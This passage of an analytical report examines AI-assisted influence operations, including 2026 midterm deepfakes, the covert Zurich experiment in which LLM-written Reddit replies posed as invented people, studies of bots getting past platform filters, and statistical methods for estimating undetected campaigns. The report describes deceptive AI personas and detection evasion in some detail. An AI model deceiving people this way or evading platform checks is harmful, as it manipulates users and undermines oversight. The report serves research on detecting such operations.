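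Very little of the public evidence involved AI. VIGINUM's report mentions generative AI only in connection with English- and French-language accounts that produced political falsehoods for profit. AI may have written some of the comments in Romania, but volunteers with instructions and influencers with scripts could have produced the same campaign without it. The Romanian case is therefore important for election law but a poor example of an AI-driven operation.

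### Warnings before the 2026 US midterms

In the weeks before the midterms of 3 November 2026, officials and researchers warned that Russia, China and Iran were using AI for disinformation, though some of the warnings were about what might happen. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported concern that foreign operators would use chatbots to plan large campaigns against the midterms, but added that it wasn't clear they were doing so.

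Researchers had firmer evidence about individual videos. On 20 October, an X account about a month old with few followers posted two videos falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Graphika judged that the videos were probably made with AI. Graphika and other researchers linked them to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos that often show real actors with AI-altered faces.

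NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the claim spread. Fifteen accounts that a researcher identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. All three had previously spread material that researchers attributed to Storm-1516, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. Other accounts then reposted it in replies to politicians and journalists. Alethea counted about 857,000 views for one video within 24 hours. Repeated use of the same large accounts was a more useful clue than the AI in the video, because many unrelated people can use the same face-changing software.

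Videos also targeted Democrats other than Talarico. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reported that videos attacking two Democratic Senate candidates misused the names and photographs of real people. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) covered fake celebrity videos that told Americans not to support Democrats.

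The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's AI Overview and Gemini, and Microsoft's Copilot, also repeated the claim about Talarico the morning after the videos appeared. There was little reliable information about the claim then, so the systems had few rebuttals to draw on. The monitoring company NewsGuard recorded the answers at the time. An outside investigator who asked the same question a month later would probably get a different answer, and couldn't tell how many voters had received the false one.

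Chatbots were also unreliable for checking whether a video was genuine. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Brennan Center tests in which most chatbots couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

### Findings after the midterms

The clearest figures published since the vote are about open political advertising, which isn't an influence operation if the sponsor identifies itself. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads.

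As of October, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the project called its estimate "almost certainly" too low because AI use is hard to detect. If researchers miss some AI-made ads whose sponsors are public, they have probably missed some covert AI-made posts too.

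There is also little evidence that these ads changed the results. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that Talarico was among the candidates most often targeted by deepfakes. He won, but he might have won by more without them. Democrats across the country did better than polls had predicted. A surprising result in Romania made many people suspect an operation, but polls can be wrong for many reasons, and neither surprise is evidence of one by itself.

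The direct audience for chatbot answers about the election was probably fairly small. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. AI summaries in search results may have reached far more people. About 40% of voters in a survey cited by Xinhua had already received election information that way.

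Claims of fraud also followed the vote. Open Measures' *After the Vote* found that many accounts called the reported totals statistically implausible on election night. Those rumours faded after President Trump told reporters he was willing to accept the results. He later shared posts questioning the election's honesty, but Open Measures didn't see the claims regain wide support. Their rise and fall seem to have depended much more on what Trump said than on any analysis of vote counts.

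The public may have to wait a long time for the US government's findings. Spy agencies completed a classified review of the 2024 election in 2025 but still hadn't released the public version by late September 2026, according to Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*. The review found no successful foreign interference, but it also found that Russia, China and Iran had run influence campaigns. Officials generally use "interference" for attacks on voting systems and "influence" for attempts to sway voters, so finding no successful interference doesn't mean that the influence campaigns had no effect.

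The public version of the US intelligence review of the 2022 midterms came out in December 2023. If the review of the 2026 midterms takes as long, Americans won't see it until December 2027. It also may not estimate how many votes foreign campaigns changed. In their public report on Russia's 2016 campaign, the intelligence agencies stated that they had not assessed its effect on the result.

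## How many operations go undetected?

Nobody knows how many influence operations go undetected. Published lists contain only the operations that somebody caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. Tests with planted accounts are better evidence, because the researchers know what there was to find. Platforms removed many of the fake accounts in these tests, but in one case accounts posting AI-written comments argued with Reddit users for four months, and Reddit learned of the project only after the researchers disclosed it. Comparing independent lists of operations could give a rough estimate of how many go undetected, but nobody seems to keep the necessary records.

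### What the lists leave out

Even counts of detected operations differ widely. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) put the number that Meta and Twitter had removed since 2016 at well over a hundred. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) used 81 documented incidents from 2014 to 2024, while the EU's diplomatic service recorded 540 in 2025 alone. These lists cover different places, and one may count dozens of incidents where another counts a single operation. The yearly rate in the EU's list is about 70 times that in the 2014–2024 list, but this doesn't mean operations became that much more common.

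In 2023 Goldstein and Lohn warned that easily caught campaigns may not represent the rest. They also thought intelligence agencies might be most likely to declassify evidence that exposes a rival during a crisis, which would make rivals' operations look more common than they are. Research on malicious software has a similar problem. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) points out that the networks authorities try to shut down may have features that made them more likely targets.

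The lists also depend on who is looking, so a country with few known operations may have few people searching for them. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Perspectives on Influence Operations Investigations* (2022), some countries needed more trained investigators, and in others investigators struggled to get platform staff to respond to their reports. Many investigators, especially in South America, Africa and Europe, believed domestic actors were the most common perpetrators.

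### Could a big operation stay hidden?

Threat reports often conclude that an operation reached few people, but operations that don't appear in these reports may have reached more.

In a hypothetical set of 100 operations, 80 are careless and have small audiences, and 20 are careful and have large ones. Investigators find 48 of the careless operations (60%) but only two of the careful ones (10%). Of the 50 operations they know about, 96% have small audiences, compared with 80% of all 100. The two with large audiences look like rare exceptions, although investigators missed 18 others.

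The main counter-argument is that an operation with a large effect is hard to hide. If it reaches millions of people, any of them might notice something odd, and journalists and rival politicians pay most attention to whatever is popular. If that is right, most undetected operations are small.

This argument works well for highly visible campaigns, such as the fake videos of James Talarico, but less well when people can see the effect and not who caused it. Newspapers in Peru and Poland covered the hoax about schools and Stepan Bandera, but connecting it to Russian operators required OpenAI's records. The argument also barely applies to a campaign that shifts opinion by a fraction of a point, because no survey would detect that.

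Wanless (2020) noted in *On Disinformation* that reach figures for known operations come largely from social media companies and the operators themselves, both of which can exaggerate how well a campaign worked.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling anyone. On the forum, which has about 3.8 million subscribers, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

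According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the system used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on replies that had earned deltas in the past. Some replies were tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model predicted from their old posts. The system generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge picked the best. A researcher then reviewed the chosen reply and posted it by hand after a random delay. The accounts also posed as invented people, including a rape survivor, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

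The researchers set up 34 accounts. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that Reddit's spam filters shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks. A shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but nobody else sees its posts. The remaining 13 posted about 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that gets around 7,000. That rate seems to be for all 13 together, since it matches the overall total. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) reports that the project produced 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas and more than 20,000 upvotes.

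Neither the forum's volunteer moderators nor Reddit knew about the experiment while it was running. The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told users on 26 April. In the announcement, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) said they would have refused permission if asked.

Reddit banned all the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results.

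Reddit's filters caught 62% of the accounts, but this didn't lead anyone to discover the experiment. A filter can block an account for looking like spam without anyone investigating who opened it or whether that person has others. So a platform that reports removing millions of fake accounts may have found very few operations.

In some ways this operation was harder to find than a political campaign would be. The archive the moderators later released contains 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions, so the accounts almost never appeared together. They also shared no message, because they argued against whatever each poster believed. A real operation has to keep returning to its cause, so comparing the meaning of its comments could help expose it. But this operation also lost 21 accounts in the first two weeks, which a professional operator would probably have avoided.

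The comments had a recognisable style. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of them claimed an identity or personal experience, and that they cited outside sources more than human replies on the forum did. But the researchers already knew which comments came from the experiment, and many sincere users also argue from personal experience.

### Fake accounts that researchers bought or built

The largest regular test covers a cruder kind of fake account. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms in late 2025 and paid commercial sellers for fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers. They identified 30,011 accounts that delivered the fake engagement. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of these accounts, up from 13% in the 2024 test.

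That average gives every platform equal weight, but removal rates varied widely. VKontakte, a Russian network, removed 96% of the accounts and X removed 82%, but Instagram removed 22% and TikTok 4%. Without VKontakte, the average would be about 43%. Removing an account also didn't always remove the fake engagement it had produced. About 70% of the fake engagement on VKontakte was still there after four weeks.

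The researchers also showed TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts. TikTok removed the fake activity from those posts but left it on the others. A platform's response to a tip can therefore be much better than its routine detection.

Sellers reuse these cheap bots for many customers, so platforms probably find them more easily than accounts built for one careful operation. The 50.4% is best read as a measure of how platforms deal with cheap, reused bots.

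For *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) built their own bots and tried to run one on each of eight platforms in June and July 2024, using GPT-4o for text and DALL-E 3 for images. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth got through. The bots eventually posted on all eight platforms, and no platform had acted against the posts by the end of July.

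For ethical reasons, most of the study's posts said only "test", and the bots never contacted anyone. The Reddit bot posted in a private forum that the researchers had created, which broke no rule. The study shows that it was easy to automate posting from an account somebody had opened by hand, but not whether the platforms would have missed a campaign.

### Can ordinary users spot an AI?

Users could in theory report what a platform's software misses. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of people who had no reason to be suspicious. The 786 adults worked on short tasks in text chats of three, in which some teammates were AI agents, and were asked only afterwards which teammates were human. They identified 31.7% of the AI teammates, but they also mistook 27.6% of the human teammates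 for AI.

Reports from users like these would be almost useless for finding AI-run accounts. If 1% of a forum's accounts were AI-run, about 1.1% of the accounts users reported would be AI-run.

A statistical model distinguished the AI teammates from the human ones with an AUC of 0.983, using features of the conversations such as tone and variety of vocabulary. But Yan and colleagues trained it on labelled conversations with the same kind of agents, and investigators facing a new operation don't have such data.

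People who know that AI is present don't always do much better. *LLMs Among Us* (2024) reported an experiment on a private Mastodon server, where people discussed politics with bots running on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude. The experiment had three four-day rounds, according to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*. Participants knew there were bots but classified other users correctly only 42% of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people trying to identify the human conversation, which came from Reddit, failed in 39% of cases.

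The most encouraging result comes from *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where people in timed group chats distinguished humans from AI with 72.1% accuracy. The AI agents wrote much longer messages than the humans, which may have made them easier to identify, and an operator could avoid this by telling the agents to be brief.

Practice seems to help too. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle school pupils played a game in which they voted on which player was an AI. Their odds of voting correctly were about 1.5 times as high on the second day as on the first, after adjusting for the round and the number of players left. Social media users rarely find out whether they guessed right, so they have less chance to learn.

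### How long operations ran before exposure

The time between an operation's first known activity and its exposure gives some idea of how long operations can last. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta describes an August 2022 report on pro-Western campaigns that were linked to the Pentagon and used well over a hundred accounts. The platforms' data on them covered almost five years, according to OODA Loop's *The Stanford Internet Observatory and Covert Influence Operations*. By contrast, the New York Times documented 304 AI-generated pro-Trump influencer accounts about three months after they appeared, although The Disinformation Observer cautions in *This Week In Disinformation 19* (2026) that they may have been a commercial content farm.

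| Case | First known activity | Exposure | Gap | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Western campaigns | About 2017 | August 2022 | Almost 5 years | Platform takedowns, then outside analysis |
| GoLaxy's reported work on Hong Kong | 2020 | 2025 | About 5 years | A leak |
| International Burke Institute | February 2025 | August 2026 | 18 months | OpenAI's records, with a tip to Meta |
| "Bogus Bylines" | July 2025 | October 2026 | 15 months | OpenAI's records |
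| CopyCop | September 2023 | May 2024 | 8 months | A slip |
| Zurich experiment | November 2024 | April 2025 | 5 months | The researchers' own disclosure |
| AI pro-Trump influencers | January 2026 | April 2026 | 3 months | Journalists |

The CopyCop row covers the period from DC Weekly's switch to AI to the exposure of the wider network. Recorded Future found the network after noticing traces of language models on fake news sites (TNW, 2024).

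These gaps can't show how long a typical operation lasts, because an operation that is still hidden has no exposure date. The bias is especially strong for AI-driven operations, because capable chatbots have been widely available only since late 2022. An operation built on them can't yet have a gap of much more than four years, and any that take ten years to expose won't be known until the 2030s.

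### Estimating the hidden total from two lists

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, would in principle work for influence operations too. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of all the fish.

As an illustration, say one team finds 40 operations and another finds 30, with ten on both lists. The first team found ten of the second team's 30, or a third. If it also found a third of all operations, its 40 imply a total of 120:

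estimated total = first list × second list / operations on both lists = 40 × 30 / 10 = 120

The two teams have seen 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 operations between them, which leaves 60 of the estimated 120 undetected. Even if the method's assumptions held, the overlap of 10 operations is so small that the total could range from roughly 70 to 160.

The assumptions wouldn't hold, though. One is that the teams work independently, but investigators share tips. Say five of the ten shared operations are on the second list only because the first team passed them on. Without the tips, the second team would have found 25 operations, five of them also on the first list, and the estimate would be 40 × 25 / 5 = 200. Tips increase the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. OpenAI's tip to Meta about the Burke Institute would increase the overlap between those two companies' lists in this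 way.

The formula also assumes that all operations are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 260, 60 easy to find and 200 hard. The first team finds half of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, or 40 in total. The second finds a third of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, or 30 in total. They would have about ten in common, nearly all easy, so the formula would again give about 120, less than half the true number. Operations that neither team could ever find don't affect the calculation, however many there are.

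Other errors make the estimate too high. If one team watches Africa and the other watches Europe, they will have few operations in common even if each finds nearly everything in its own region. Teams may also miss matches because they give the same operation different names. Missing five of the ten matches would double the estimate to 240.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate based on real threat reports. A good estimate would be hard to make from what companies publish now, because their reports rarely make clear which findings were independent, and *Influence Operations in Social Networks* notes that little research yet compares operations within a standard framework.

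### What a real estimate would need

A shared register of incidents would help most with matching. Each entry would need to list the operation's dates, websites and accounts, who found it, and whether they had a tip. Statisticians could then leave out the cases that came from tips. With three or more lists, they could also partly correct for teams that tend to find the same operations.

Planted campaigns would measure recall directly. A platform's managers could agree to a harmless test without telling the staff who look for operations, which would avoid the worst problems of the Zurich experiment. If the staff found five of 20 planted campaigns, their recall would be about 25%, so 30 real discoveries would suggest a total of about 120 operations. But with only 20 planted campaigns, sampling error alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 350. The planted campaigns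 would also have to resemble real ones, including the quiet ones that Antonakaki and Ioannidis found so hard to detect.

Outside audits can show that a platform has missed something. Democracy Reporting International monitored five elections in 2024 and 2025 and found 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated political parties or candidates. TikTok removed about 580 of them (78.9%) after the group reported them. These figures don't give the total number of such accounts, because the group will have missed some as well.

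Running a detector over a random sample of accounts looks like a shortcut, but the detector's mistakes can swamp the result. The test that Yang and Menczer built flagged hundreds of random Twitter accounts in 2023, when they believed AI-run bots were still rare there. If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can correct for them:

share of operation accounts = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

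If a detector flags 1.2% of accounts, with 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate, then about 0.34% of accounts belong to influence operations. If the false positive rate is really 1.1%, the estimate falls by half, to 0.17%. The estimate therefore requires extremely precise error rates, measured on accounts like those in the sample.

Experts could instead examine a random sample of accounts by hand, using the platform's login records. If one account in 1,000 belonged to an operation, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of them. This method would estimate the number of operation accounts much better than the number of operations, because a network of 35 accounts, like the one Meta removed in August 2026, would almost certainly have no accounts in the sample.
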